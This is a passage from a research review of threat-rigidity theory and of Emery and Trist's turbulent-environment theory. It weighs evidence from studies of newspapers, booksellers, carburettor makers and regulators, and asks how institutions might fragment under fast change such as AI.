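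*How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (Asija and Ringov, 2025) came closer to a causal test. Asija and Ringov studied the threat that a company's knowledge will leak, using data on listed American manufacturers between 1991 and 2015. They used a quasi-natural experiment, in which an outside change alters the threat to some firms more than others, roughly as an experimenter would. They concluded that the threat made firms' research and development less dynamic. They expected the effect to be stronger where competition was fierce, and weaker in firms that had spare money or were good at absorbing outside knowledge. This is better evidence that threat comes before reduced change, but it concerns only the outcome, and the narrowing of information and control still has to be inferred.

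*Managerial autism*, by Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, examined five young Australian firms that were growing fast around the time of the global financial crisis. It suggested that rigidity was a cause of trouble as well as a consequence, because inflexible ways of managing staff performance were likely to create more stress. Five firms are too few to establish this, but a survey that finds rigid managers in threatened companies can't rule it out unless it also shows which came first.

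### Imagined threats

For *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) wrote six business scenarios, each with a possible innovation, and gave each scenario a threat version and an opportunity version. In their first experiment, 150 Americans recruited online read three threat versions and three opportunity versions and decided each time whether to innovate. They chose to innovate in 72% of the opportunity scenarios and 65% of the threat scenarios.

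Participants were also asked which option had the more uncertain outcome. They picked innovation 74% of the time for opportunities and 66% for threats, so innovating seemed relatively less risky under threat. Zürn and his co-authors used this difference to reconcile rigidity with prospect theory. They argued that a person who seeks risk under threat need not innovate if keeping the old product also looks like a gamble. This explains only part of the result, because participants still saw innovation as the riskier choice in about two-thirds of the threats, and simple prospect theory would then predict more innovation, not less.

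The gap was larger in a second experiment with 149 usable participants, where 77% innovated when they faced opportunities and 58% when they faced threats. This time the participants first rated how much they would regret a failed innovation, and they expected more regret under threat. Zürn and colleagues suspected that asking the question had enlarged the gap by bringing regret to mind. They tentatively described regret as a partial explanation of rigidity, but it appears to explain very little, because accounting for regret changed the estimated effect of threat only from −0.926 to −0.901.

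Zürn and colleagues presented their work as the first experimental evidence that threats cause rigidity. That claim is too strong because earlier group experiments had tested the idea, though few of them concerned decisions to innovate. The scenarios also had no neutral version, so the gap could have arisen because opportunities made people bolder while threats had no effect. Most participants chose to innovate even under threat, which fits poorly with rigidity. They were members of the public making hypothetical decisions with no jobs or money at stake, and Zürn and colleagues called for replications with executives.

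### How researchers measure threat

In 1999 Amabile and Conti wrote that threat rigidity theory had considerable empirical support, mainly from studies of organisational crises. The 2025 review by DeBode and colleagues, besides criticising neglected assumptions, found that the theory had developed little. Both assessments can be right. Many studies show that organisations in difficulty become more cautious, as the theory predicts, but far fewer measure the steps that distinguish it from other explanations of caution. The downsizing study, for example, cites the theory for a mechanism that the study does not test, though it is more open about this than most.

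People's memory of a threat can also be affected by the outcome that researchers are using it to explain. Suppose a researcher asks a bakery's owner, a year after the supermarket opened, how threatening the news had felt. The owner will probably remember dread if the shop has closed, but may see the news as the push the business needed if it has prospered. Amabile and Conti reduced this bias by asking people about their current working conditions at each stage, but a researcher who arrives after a crisis can't do this.

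Surveys are also harder to interpret when the same person reports both the threat and the response. An unhappy employee may give poor ratings to the company's prospects, its managers and its openness to ideas, so these ratings will be correlated even if the managers have changed nothing. Surveys of workers facing AI can have the same problem. Records of meetings, messages and decisions are better evidence, and Kamphuis's logs show how much such records can add.

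Inferring an organisation's behaviour from a small group's is riskier still. A laboratory team lasts about an hour and has no budget, rival department or history, whereas a ministry has laws governing who may decide and officials who remember the last crisis. Those laws and memories could strengthen the effects of threat or block them. Driskell and Salas cautioned that nobody knew whether group size changed the result.

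### How strong is each link?

The best-supported claim is that threat narrows the information people use. Gladstein and Reilly found this in a business game, Kamphuis found it in logged behaviour, and threatened people in the studies of task conflict clung to their first views. Driskell and Salas found that people listened more to a partner under threat, but the students in their experiment had no other sources to neglect. I am less confident that the claim holds for whole institutions, because none of the company studies directly counted the sources that leaders used before and after a threat.

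The evidence on whether threat tightens control is mixed. Argote and her co-authors found that it did, as did Kamphuis. Gladstein and Reilly did not, and Driskell and Salas found that leaders listened more. The finding that juniors defer is more consistent. For whole societies, Driskell and Salas cite a 1940 historical study which found that practically every dictatorship it examined had followed a period of stress or emergency. But a study that starts with dictatorships misses the emergencies that didn't lead to one. Threat can concentrate control, but how often it does so in large organisations is uncertain.

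The least supported part of threat-rigidity theory is the claim that narrower information and tighter control lead organisations to repeat familiar actions. Firms under pressure do seem to try fewer new things, but this doesn't show that they repeat old responses, and lack of money could explain it. Clark Gilbert's study of newspapers treats reluctance to spend and reluctance to change routines as separate problems. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and co-authors replicated and extended that study, according to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. *Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994) developed and tested a model in which organisations draw on existing programmes in a predictable order, but it concerned familiar threats, for which an existing programme may be just what they need. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* disputes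 the theory more broadly, arguing that firms facing a new technology respond actively and rationally.

Laboratory experiments can't easily show whether threatened teams return to habit. Kamphuis found that threatened teams planned badly, but the participants were civilians planning a military evacuation, so they had no old routine to fall back on.

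## How did established firms respond to earlier technologies?

Unlike the civilians in Kamphuis's experiment, newspapers had many old routines to fall back on when publishing moved online. Reporters wrote for a nightly deadline, editors chose stories to fit a fixed number of pages, and sales staff sold space to local shops and to people advertising a car or a flat. The web put the income from this work at risk. A publisher could respond by spending nothing on the new medium, or by spending heavily and then running the website like a printed paper. These responses can have different causes and need different remedies, even though both look like resistance to change.

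### Eight newspapers go online

Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, studied eight newspapers belonging to four parent companies. *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) draws on 62 interviews, 33 internal documents and 24 field observations. Gilbert divided inertia, an organisation's failure to change when its surroundings do, into resource rigidity, the failure to move money, staff and attention to a new activity, and routine rigidity, the failure to change the processes that use those resources.

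Seven of the eight newspapers invested more in online publishing once their managers saw the technology as a threat. But fewer people made the decisions, and most of the newspapers experimented less with their websites. The threat reduced resource rigidity, which is the failure to change what a firm invests in, but worsened routine rigidity, which is the failure to change how it works.

The table uses invented figures to show how Gilbert's pattern might look at a city newspaper that starts a small website as a sideline and begins to lose its classified advertisers two years later.

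| | Before the threat | After the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on the website | $200,000 | $3 million |
| Website staff | 3 | 30 |
| Who approves a new feature | The website's editor | The publisher and the heads of the print departments |
| Who sells the advertising | A web salesperson, to any business | The print sales team, as an extra for print customers |
| What readers find online | Whatever the web staff want to try | Mostly the stories in that day's paper |

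This newspaper's budget looks bold and doesn't reveal the rigidity evident in its meetings. Kreiser and colleagues' figures on capital allocation could miss the same kind of rigidity, because a firm can change its spending without changing its habits.

The publisher in the example also has an ordinary reason to tighten control. Most companies supervise a $3 million project more closely than a $200,000 one, even when nobody is worried. Some of the contraction of authority that Gilbert saw may therefore have come from the size of the investment rather than directly from the threat.

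Another reason for caution about the result is that the eight newspapers had only four owners. A parent company can influence the budgets of all its papers, so the eight are not independent tests. Newspapers were also building websites during the internet boom of the late 1990s, when many companies that felt no threat spent heavily online. However, Gilbert's documents and field observations do not depend on managers' memories.

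Even so, the study's findings fit poorly with any simple version of threat rigidity. The 1981 theory predicts that threatened publishers would hold on to print, but most of them put more money into its online rival. Prospect theory explains the spending better, but it explains little about who then approves a new feature on the website.

### Threat for the parent, opportunity for the new unit

Gilbert thought that managers would also respond poorly to a new technology if it were presented as an opportunity to avoid the rigidity that threat causes. In a 2002 summary in Nieman Reports, he warned that a business presented as an opportunity tends to suffer from "chronic undercommitment". Presenting it as a threat brings aggressive commitment, but managers then use the money narrowly, around the resources they already have.

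The summary gives early portable radios as an example of the problem. Established manufacturers dismissed the newcomers' radios as badly made. Teenagers bought them anyway so they could listen to rock and roll away from their parents, and a new market grew before the older companies noticed it. Those companies eventually responded, but they did so rigidly.

Gilbert found that outside influence, structural separation and a sense of opportunity relaxed newspapers' routines. Outside influence comes from people beyond the newspaper business who help shape the online venture, so that its plan does not simply copy the print operation. A structurally separate venture has its own staff, routines and authority. Its managers can then treat the web as an opportunity and experiment with it, while the parent company keeps funding the venture because it still sees the web as a threat.

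Gilbert's *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* (2006) examined this arrangement more closely by following one newspaper organisation's response to digital publishing over time. "Residual fit" means that the old business still suits part of its market, so the company can't simply close it. Gilbert concluded that a firm can hold both the threat view and the opportunity view if it creates separate units. People within each unit then have little need to reconcile the two views, and the units can act differently at the same time.

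Separation moves the disagreement up to the senior managers, who have to handle the inconsistencies between the units. Suppose the bakery's owner opens the breakfast café next door and gives it its own manager. The owner still worries about the supermarket, while the café's manager thinks about commuters. One day the manager asks to buy rolls from the supermarket because they cost less than the bakery's. Separation let the manager form an independent view of the business, but only the owner can decide where the café buys its rolls.

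### Gilbert as a newspaper executive

Gilbert later had the chance to apply these ideas as head of the company that publishes the *Deseret News* in Salt Lake City. According to Pew Research Center, the paper's display advertising fell 30% and its classified revenue fell 70% between 2008 and 2010. Gilbert was originally asked to write a digital business plan, but the task grew into a redesign of the whole company.

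In January 2010 the company formed Deseret Digital Media, a unit that included the websites of the newspaper and KSL, a television and radio station. Some months later it launched Deseret Connect, which enlisted about 3,000 people from the community to contribute articles for print and the web. In an overview of four newspapers, Pew Research Center said the lesson from Deseret was to manage the digital and legacy businesses separately. Gilbert compared the old business to a crocodile, a prehistoric creature that will shrink but can survive, and the digital business to a mammal.

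Adweek's *Deseret News President and CEO Clark Gilbert Urges Old-Media Holdouts to Reconsider* reported that the company also dismissed 43% of the newspaper's editorial staff, combined the paper's reporters with those of its television and radio stations, and recruited people with digital experience. The company therefore merged its separate newsrooms while separating digital work from print. Gilbert was also telling other executives that fewer than one in ten traditional media outlets would survive. This message was very threatening, although he wanted digital staff to see an opportunity, but it is consistent with the 2006 study, in which views of threat and opportunity exist side by side.

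Nieman Lab reported that digital revenue had grown by more than 50% a year for three years, more than tripling, and had passed 25% of total revenue. Falling print income could explain part of the rise in digital's share, but not the growth in digital revenue itself.

The cause of the growth is less clear. Nieman Lab credited both the separate digital unit and a focused editorial strategy for a national audience, and the company had also changed many of its staff. No similar newspaper made all the other changes but kept print and digital together. The person who proposed the theory was also running the company, so the case is better evidence that a newspaper could follow the advice than that the advice is right.

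### Booksellers and phone companies

*Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021) provides a more independent check. It uses longitudinal data, which follow the same organisations over time. According to ESCP, the companies were German booksellers and European mobile phone operators. All of them faced discontinuous change, which upsets an industry's assumptions about how to create value and earn money from it.

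König and colleagues first checked whether Gilbert's findings held in these industries and found what they called important anomalies. Gilbert had treated threat and opportunity as opposite ends of one scale, but no position on that scale consistently explained what the companies did. They therefore replaced the scale with two separate perceptions: whether managers expected a gain or a loss, and how much control they felt they had. This distinguishes a bookseller who expects to lose customers to online shops but has a plan to win them back from one who expects the same loss and feels helpless.

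The table compares Gilbert's main claims with the revised theory.

| Gilbert's claim | What König and colleagues concluded | Did the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers must see a threat before they release resources | They can also release them for an expected gain, at least if they find the change especially relevant and feel strongly in control | No |
| Seeing a threat is enough to release resources | An imminent loss does this only if managers feel a moderate level of control | Only under that condition |
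| Threat makes routines more rigid | Expected loss and low control can do this by making resource rigidity worse | In part, for a different reason |
| A separate unit helps its staff to see an opportunity | The unit forms its own identity, which creates a sense of gain and control | Yes |

FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists this as the only replication of Gilbert's work and records the outcome as "mixed", which seems fair. The replication supported the benefit of separation and found that an expected loss led some firms to invest, but it did not support the claim that managers need to feel threatened before they will spend.

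The finding about moderate control is the most useful for comparing the theories. It is plausible that managers who feel helpless see no point in spending money and those who feel completely secure see no need to. Firms that expect a loss invest if they have some control, roughly as prospect theory predicts, but hold back if they have little, as threat rigidity predicts. March and Shapira's interviews with managers were consistent with this pattern.

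It also suggests that not all of Gilbert's newspapers were under threat in the strict sense, because publishers who were confident in their investment plans may have felt in control.

König and colleagues also disagreed with Gilbert about how resources and routines are connected. In the newspapers Gilbert studied, funding increased while routines became more rigid. The later study found that both kinds of rigidity can get worse together. For example, a bookshop that gives its website no staff has nobody to try out a new way of selling, so its old routines continue. A bigger budget would help this bookshop, but not one with a well-funded website whose managers forbid experiments.

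König and colleagues developed the revised theory from the same companies that had exposed the problems with the old one, so it still needs a test on new cases. Its ideas were also not entirely new. König's earlier dissertation, *Cognitive Framing and Incumbent Inertia in Response to Technological Discontinuities*, had already used perceptions of gain, loss and control to explain how booksellers responded to online retailing. The phone companies are therefore the newer evidence. The idea of "moderate" control is also flexible enough that a researcher could easily fit it to a firm's behaviour after the fact.

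People who tell success stories often make a similar mistake by starting with a firm that survived. IESE Insight's *How did Barnes & Noble survive the threat of Amazon?* attributes the American bookseller's survival to treating the threat as an opportunity to innovate. This fits the finding that an expected gain can prompt action, but one survivor's story can't show whether the owners of shops that closed had been just as optimistic.

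### Firms that fight back

Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow have more directly disputed the view that incumbents are rigid. In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, they argued that researchers should judge firms by what was knowable when the new technology appeared. By that standard, companies innovate, move resources around and recombine old and new ideas. The result can be a "last gasp", an unexpected burst of improvement in the old technology that may give the company false hope or defeat the newcomer.

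Electronic fuel injection eventually replaced carburettors, the devices that mix fuel with air in older car engines. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* (2024) covers every firm in the carburettor industry from 1979 to 1992, so its results aren't skewed towards the famous failures. Furr and Snow found that firms' efforts to fight back improved their products, delayed the replacement and helped many of them survive.

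INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption* reports that the manufacturers slowed the adoption of fuel injection by about 25%, or one year, and that about 18% of car models kept carburettors for that extra year. According to the article, firms that went on improving the carburettor made faster technical progress than before the threat, but ended up with a much smaller and more specialised group of customers. Firms that built a hybrid of the carburettor and fuel injection improved their traditional carburettors more slowly, but their hybrids performed better, and they were more likely to survive and to switch successfully to fuel injection.

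Hybrids seem to have helped partly because firms learned from making them. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that firms that made hybrids used knowledge from the new technology to improve the current one. Firms with better hybrids also later made better products in the next generation. But stronger firms may have been the ones able to build good hybrids, so the hybrids may not fully explain the better products that followed.

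Keeping an old product can also be a sensible choice. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, pointed out that customers want different things, so an old technology may find a secure position with some of them after losing the rest. Some threats also never materialize. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of turbine-powered cars, which never displaced ordinary ones despite early excitement. A car maker that ignored them would have been right, though it could have looked rigid at the time.

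McGrath summarises a 2008 article in which Snow found two reasons for the last gasps of old technologies. Old technologies borrow improvements that engineers developed for new ones. They also lose the markets where they perform worst, which raises their average performance even if nobody has improved anything. Snow rejected the usual explanation, that worried managers invest urgently in the old technology.

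McGrath gives the example of steel, where mini-mills, which are smaller and cheaper plants, took the low end of the market from the large integrated mills. Suppose a large mill sells $100 million of basic steel at a 2% profit and $100 million of better steel at 10%. It earns $12 million, or 6% of its sales. If a mini-mill takes all the basic business, the large mill earns $10 million, or 10% of its sales. Its managers can report a much better profit margin even though the company is making less money. The real integrated mills' margins improved in this way before a massive restructuring of their industry.

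The carburettor makers who retreated to a small group of customers may have benefited from the same effect. Some of their products' progress could reflect which customers remained rather than how inventive the engineers were.

Furr and Snow have good evidence that threatened firms do not simply wait to be replaced. This does not rule out threat rigidity, because an active firm can still be rigid. A carburettor maker that puts its best engineers to work on a better carburettor is putting more effort into what it has practised most. The hybrids are stronger evidence against the theory, since a firm had to learn something unfamiliar to build one. But the carburettor findings concern products, delay and survival, and do not show whether directors heard from fewer people or took more decisions themselves. Gilbert's study of newspapers shows that both can happen even while a company spends boldly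 on a new technology.

### From companies to regulators and professions

The publishers, booksellers and carburettor makers could largely decide how to spend their own money, but a regulator often can't. Its leaders may be alarmed about AI and want to hire fifty engineers, but still have to wait for the legislature to approve a budget. An outsider would mistake this lack of permission for resource rigidity. Many of a regulator's routines are also required by law. A 60-day public consultation may look like an old habit even when a statute requires it. The evidence from companies applies better to what the agency's leaders control, such as whom they ask for advice and whether they let staff try a new way of reviewing applications.

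Structural separation is also riskier in government. A newspaper's digital unit can offer advertisers different terms from the print department and, at worst, annoy a customer. If a medicines regulator opened a separate AI unit with its own standards of evidence, two companies with similar diagnostic tools might get different answers because they applied to different offices, and the company that lost could go to court. Separation would probably burden officials more than it burdened the senior managers Gilbert studied, because officials have to justify unequal treatment.

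Officials may also find it harder to see a new technology as an opportunity. A publisher who backs a good website earns money from it, but an official who approves a useful AI product gets no share of the profits and can expect blame if the product hurts someone. If König and colleagues are right, a regulator that expects harm from AI and feels unable to influence it won't spend much on the problem or change its own way of working. This is only an extrapolation from bookshops and phone companies, but researchers could check it by asking officials how much control they feel they have.

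How well the newspaper evidence applies to the professions depends on the kind of organisation. It applies fairly directly to a law firm or a private clinic, which is a business whose owners can hire engineers, set up a separate unit or close an old service. A medical council that licenses doctors is closer to a regulator. Its legal powers may also give its leaders a strong sense of control, and König and colleagues theorise that an expected loss prompts investment only when that sense is moderate. Leaders who feel sure the law will protect the council's members might therefore do as little as leaders who feel helpless.

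Survival is a poor measure of success for bodies such as medical licensing councils. A carburettor firm that still existed in 1992 had kept some customers, but a licensing council can last for decades because the law requires doctors to belong to it.

A profession could easily repeat the steel mills' mistake. Suppose AI takes over simple tax returns and accountants keep the complicated ones. Their average fee per client will rise even if their total income falls. A professional association that watched only the average would conclude its members were doing well.

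## Why might fast change divide institutions from one another?

Each carburettor maker could decide for itself whether to build a hybrid, but many organisations can't decide alone. A hospital's plans for a new technology depend on what insurers will pay for, what medical schools teach and what the regulator allows, and each of those bodies is making its own plans. These organisations have a lot to gain from working together. The theory of segmentation tries to explain why very fast change might divide them instead.

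### Four types of environment

The idea of a turbulent environment comes from the social scientists Fred Emery and Eric Trist. In *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (1965), they sorted organisations' surroundings into four types by how closely outside events are connected to one another. The table applies these types to someone who sells bread.

| Type | Surroundings | Example | What works |
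|---|---|---|---|
| Placid, randomised | Opportunities and dangers change little and are scattered at random | A pedlar walks from farm to farm without knowing who will want bread | Trial and error |
| Placid, clustered | They change little but occur together in predictable ways | Hungry commuters gather at the station every morning | A plan for reaching the best position |
| Disturbed-reactive | Similar organisations want the same position and react to one another | Two bakeries compete for the only empty shop at the station | Moves that allow for a rival's reply, and sometimes a truce |
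| Turbulent | The surroundings also change through their own dynamics | Commuters start working from home, the railway cuts its trains and the landlord turns the shops into flats | Cooperation, because nobody can cope alone |

Emery and Trist expected most organisations to face a mixture of types of environment. Two frontier labs racing to release a better model are in a disturbed-reactive environment, because each can guess what the other wants. Their environment becomes turbulent if the models change how schools set exams and courts treat copyright, and the reactions of schools and courts then change what the labs can sell.

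Turbulence in the original sense therefore requires more than fierce competition. Selsky, Goes and Babüroğlu (2007), in *Contrasting perspectives of strategy making*, returned to that sense and contrasted it with the one more familiar in business strategy research. They attributed the high volatility of some industries to effects that emerge across a whole field and to positive feedback, in which a change sets off more change in the same direction.

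### Why separate plans fail

One of Emery and Trist's two cases was a British canning company whose main product, a canned vegetable, had about 65% of its market. The company spent several million pounds on an automated factory designed only for long runs of that product. During construction, the end of post-war controls on steel and tin made cans cheap, and small firms began canning imported fruit. The new frozen-food industry left large crops that were unsuitable for freezing but good enough to can, and the small firms bought these cheaply to keep their machines working in winter. They also supplied supermarkets that wanted vegetables to sell under their own names. Within three years the small firms had taken more than half of the canned vegetable's market.

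A good forecast of any one of these changes would not have helped the company much, because the damage came from their combination. Its managers first put enormous effort into defending the traditional product. Then the board split over whether to supply the cheaper market, and the parent group stepped in. This looks like threat rigidity followed by a quarrel, though Emery and Trist wrote 16 years before Staw and colleagues and did not record whether the managers had begun to consult fewer people. The case illustrates the danger of an organisation planning on its own, but the company eventually recovered with a different range of products, so it does not prove that a single organisation can never adapt.

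In a turbulent field, the effects of an action may grow as they spread. In *The Next Thirty Years*, Emery (1967) described how Dutch manufacturers caused a crisis in the national margarine market by adding a chemical to stop margarine spattering. Emery also noted that fishing boats competing as if the stock were fixed can cause it to collapse.

Suppose four villages share a lake whose fish increase by 200 tonnes a year. Each village catches 60 tonnes a year, so together they take 240 and the stock shrinks. If one village cuts its catch to 50 tonnes, the total is still 230. To stop the decline by itself, it would have to cut its catch to 20 tonnes while the others kept taking 60 each. No village can make a sensible plan without knowing what the other three will do.

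Emery and Trist's other case, the National Farmers Union, is closer to segmentation because its members were supposed to act together. More than 200,000 of the 250,000 farmers in England and Wales belonged to it. The union asked for help with what seemed to be poor communication between its headquarters and branches, but Emery and Trist traced the trouble to changes outside the union. For two decades it had negotiated price support with a government that wanted plenty of home-grown food in case of war. Nuclear weapons weakened that reason for support, and farmers faced more competition from one another and from abroad. A few giant firms also came to dominate the supply of fertiliser and machinery, and a few others came to dominate food processing and distribution.

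Emery and Trist thought that farmers could stay reasonably independent as a group only if most of them gave the union some control over what they grew, to what standard and how they sold it. The farmers hated the idea, and progress was slow and full of conflict. But turbulence may have had little to do with this. Farmers on small family farms and those on large mechanised ones had different interests once they could no longer rely on the same subsidy, and they might have quarrelled even if the change had been gradual and predictable.

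Emery and Trist hoped that shared values could hold such a field together, because a rule that everyone accepts saves each member from predicting everyone else's behaviour. They offered professional associations as a model of cooperation without much formal hierarchy, but this model is awkward for AI, which threatens professions along with other institutions. They also thought that new values take at least a generation to spread through a society, and wondered whether that would be fast enough.

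### Emery's three defences

In the 1967 paper, Emery wrote that when people's surroundings become too complicated to handle, they can simplify the world for themselves through superficiality, segmentation or dissociation.

Superficiality means that people no longer care much which problem they respond to. Emery compared it to an animal in a puzzle box trying one thing after another, guided by its own prejudices rather than by how the box works. An organisation can do something similar by selling so many products that it hardly matters whether any one of them succeeds. The owner of a gift shop on the bakery's street might add phone cases, then candles, then coffee, without asking why customers had left.

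Segmentation, which Emery also called fragmentation, grows out of specialisation. A society develops specialised parts to cope with complexity, which makes it easier for each part to pursue its own ends without regard to the whole. A part that acts alone risks serious mistakes, but these may seem no worse than the complexity it is trying to escape. An example is a butcher who makes a private deal with the supermarket.

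In dissociation, people give less thought to the possible effects of others' behaviour when deciding what to do. Emery's examples were a football team put together at the last minute, whose players see each situation differently, and new prisoners who don't want to mix. The butcher knows what the traders' association wants and does something else. The café owners would be dissociated if they planned their outdoor seating without finding out when the butcher's deliveries arrive.

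Later writers in this tradition describe such responses as maladaptive. In 1967 Emery called them "passive adaptation" and compared them to psychological defence mechanisms. For a time they may well protect whoever uses them, but Emery thought that all three turn people's attention to the here and now and drain energy from the larger system. They also reinforce one another. If the café owners stop asking about the butcher's plans, the butcher has less reason to attend meetings.

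Emery's evidence was impressionistic. The evidence for superficiality came largely from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's criticism of industrial society and a therapist's observations of patients. The examples of segmentation included the urban poor, Welsh and Breton communities, and the widening gulf between rich and poor countries. Emery did not think this was enough to show that fragmentation was becoming a goal in itself, and judged that no modern industrial nation had obviously lost the ability to adapt in other ways. Emery urged societies to collect statistics on these processes as keenly as they collect weather data.

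### When the field runs out of capacity

Emery's defences mostly concern attention and loyalty. *Hyperturbulence and the Emergence of Type 5 Environments*, by Joseph McCann and John Selsky, adds the problem of scarcity. Members of an overstretched field try to protect the capacity they have by dividing the field into sheltered enclaves and disordered vortices.

An invented example shows why refusing to share resources can be a sensible response. Ten clinics share 20 infection specialists. When a new disease spreads, each clinic needs at least three specialists to stay open safely. If they share the specialists equally, each clinic has two and all ten must close. If five clinics hire three each and refuse to lend them out, those five can stay open, while the other five have one each and must close.

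The partition adds no specialists, but it keeps enough of them together to be useful. It also leaves patients at half the clinics without care unless the open clinics admit them. All ten clinics could instead agree to concentrate the specialists in five well-placed buildings and send every patient there. That would be coordination rather than segmentation, but the staffing would be identical, so an observer would have to check where the patients go to tell the two apart.

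McCann and Selsky argued that how quickly and widely enclaves form depends on how well members can tell helpful relationships from harmful ones, end the harmful ones by becoming more self-sufficient, and keep outsiders out. Wealthy organisations with many staff will probably find this easier. Others may also need their help most, so even a few of them withdrawing could do a lot of damage.

Oğuz Babüroğlu proposed a different fifth type of environment. In 1967 Emery had mentioned "vortical processes" as something that might lie beyond turbulence, but did not pursue the idea because it was hard to imagine anyone adapting to them. Babüroğlu's *The vortical environment*, first published in 1988, took it up because of growing evidence that people were responding badly to turbulence. It describes stalemate, polarisation and "monothematic dogmatism" as second-order maladaptive responses, and argues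 that they freeze the connections between organisations while leaving turbulence uneven.

On the bakery's street, the café owners and the butcher would reach a stalemate if each could block the other's plan for the car park. The dispute would be polarised if every trader had to pick a side. A dogmatic group might blame every problem, from rents to litter, on parking. By then, a trader with a good idea about online orders would find nobody willing to discuss it.

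McCann and Selsky's vortex is a disordered area, whereas Babüroğlu's vortical environment, despite the similar name, is one whose connections have frozen. A vortical environment is also easy to mistake for threat rigidity. If ten agencies all keep their old rules, each may have stopped listening, or each may want to change but need the consent of another agency that refuses. To find out which had happened, researchers would have to look at the proposals that failed as well as the rules that survived.

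### Divisions inside an organisation

Organisations can also divide internally, for reasons that have little to do with their neighbours. In *The Change Masters*, Kanter (1983) contrasted integrated American companies, which treated a problem as part of a larger whole, with segmented ones, which defined it as narrowly as possible and kept the people working on it apart. Researchers call the second habit segmentalism. New ideas sometimes appear in segmented companies, but according to Kanter they do not survive their first trials or spread widely.

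Suppose a hospital buys an AI program that writes up doctors' notes. The IT department handles complaints that the program is slow, the legal department handles a patient's complaint about privacy, and the head nurse deals with a shortage of staff to check the notes. Each does their job properly, but nobody asks whether the hospital should use the program in fewer wards, because none of them is responsible for that decision.

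Kanter's argument complicates Gilbert's advice to newspapers, because a separate digital unit can become another isolated compartment. If senior managers neglect the links between the units, the digital unit's discoveries may never reach the rest of the company.

Segmentalism can also exist long before a threat. Kanter was explaining why some companies are better at innovation, and if a company has always worked in compartments, fast change did not divide it. Her comparison also has a weakness, because she drew lessons from exemplary companies, and people may describe a successful company as open and cooperative partly because they know it succeeded.

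Kim Cameron, David Whetten and Myung Kim (1987) studied a more political kind of division, the competing interest groups that can form in declining organisations. People in Kanter's segmented company fail to see how their problems are connected, whereas interest groups may fight because they do see the connection. If a shrinking university has money for either a chemistry laboratory or a language department, for example, better communication will not provide the money for both. This resembles Staw and colleagues' prediction that members who expect to lose will turn on one another.

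However, decline and turbulence can occur separately. A school can lose pupils slowly and predictably for 20 years, and a frontier lab can grow rapidly in an unpredictable field. Findings about shrinking organisations may help to explain a profession that is losing members, but they are a poor guide to a company that is hiring quickly.

### How much have researchers measured?

The literature on turbulence has been influential but has produced few direct tests. Fred Emery's short commentary, *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), remarked that the label "turbulent" had caught the eye, "if not much more". Merrelyn Emery's *Fifty Years On* (2026) reports more than 7,000 citations of the 1965 paper but repeats his complaint that people often cite it but rarely use it.

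Merrelyn Emery, who worked in the same tradition, is more confident about the theory. She writes that research has validated the clustered, disturbed-reactive and turbulent types of environment. But she also corrects the 1965 paper, noting that later research did not confirm its claim that organisations in placid, clustered environments tend to grow large and hierarchical. She treats Babüroğlu's frozen environment as a theoretical limit that real fields can only approach.

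Some of the article's evidence comes from planning meetings at which groups listed changes in the world around them and then described the future they wanted. In the 1970s many groups split over their attitudes to authority. This conflict faded, and from about the mid-1980s participants argued more about which future was likely than about which was desirable. Merrelyn Emery interprets this as a sign that uncertainty had eased. The meetings are a useful long-term record of what people disagreed about, but her explanation is hard to check because much else changed between the 1970s and the 1980s.

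Another difficulty is that the article dates the turbulent environment from about 1953 to the present. If so, turbulence alone can't explain why a group of institutions worked together in 1995 but had stopped cooperating by 2025. The theory would need a measure of how turbulent each period was.

The other works mainly offer concepts and cases. Emery and Trist described one company and one union, and Selsky and colleagues used two illustrations from American healthcare. McCann and Selsky gave examples of enclaves and vortices, and Babüroğlu offered a conceptual scheme. These are good reasons to look for segmentation, but they are not estimates of how much more often fields divide when change is fast. A test would compare many fields that changed at different speeds and count how often their members shared data, planned together or recognised one another's decisions before and after the change.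 It would also need to include fields that held together, because researchers are drawn to the ones that broke up.

### The case for divided authority

Scholars of polycentric governance, most famously the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, argue that dividing authority among several independent decision-makers allows experiments and limits how many places make the same mistake. When neighbouring towns run their own schools, for example, one town can try a new way of teaching reading. If it fails, the other towns' pupils are unharmed and their teachers know what to avoid.

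Emery's own paper supports parts of this argument. It quotes the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby, who warned that a richly connected system may take impractically long to adapt as it grows. Smaller and more separate parts can adjust sooner. Specialised parts can also stand in for one another, as when troops load ships during a dockers' strike.

A formula that Emery used for another purpose shows how independence limits error. When the errors in the parts of a system are independent, the total error is

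total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

where each e is the typical error of one part. Suppose four regions each estimate how many nurses they will need, and each estimate is typically wrong by 100. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the national total will typically be wrong by √(4 × 100²), or 200. If all four regions rely on the same faulty forecast, their errors add up and the total is wrong by 400. Close cooperation can therefore have a cost, because organisations that share their information and assumptions may also share their mistakes.

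The centres of a polycentric system decide separately, but they can still watch one another, make agreements and settle disputes, so the system is not necessarily segmented. Emery similarly held that fragmentation could be adaptive if looser links developed between the parts, so that each could govern itself while knowing the state, capacities and goals of the whole. In 1967 Emery thought national planning was beginning to supply such links, though perhaps later than the fragmentation required.

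### When division becomes harmful

Division does most harm when one member's decisions injure the others. Failed reading lessons mostly harm the town that tried them, but a village that overfishes a shared lake does much of the harm to its neighbours. Emery and Trist thought organisations in turbulent fields were often in the villages' position, because these fields contain dissimilar organisations whose fortunes rise and fall together.

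The benefits of experiments also depend on what the members tell one another and how quickly they can learn. If a town hides its bad results, the next town may repeat the mistake. If an experiment takes three years and the technology changes completely in one, even an honest report may arrive too late to be much use. Very fast change therefore weakens the case for separate experiments, although it also makes a single rule more likely to be wrong.

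Scarce capacity matters too. Ten agencies with two experts each may all fail at a job that one agency with 20 experts could do. An enclave solves this problem for its members, but it harms the field if the work it refuses falls on organisations that can't do it.

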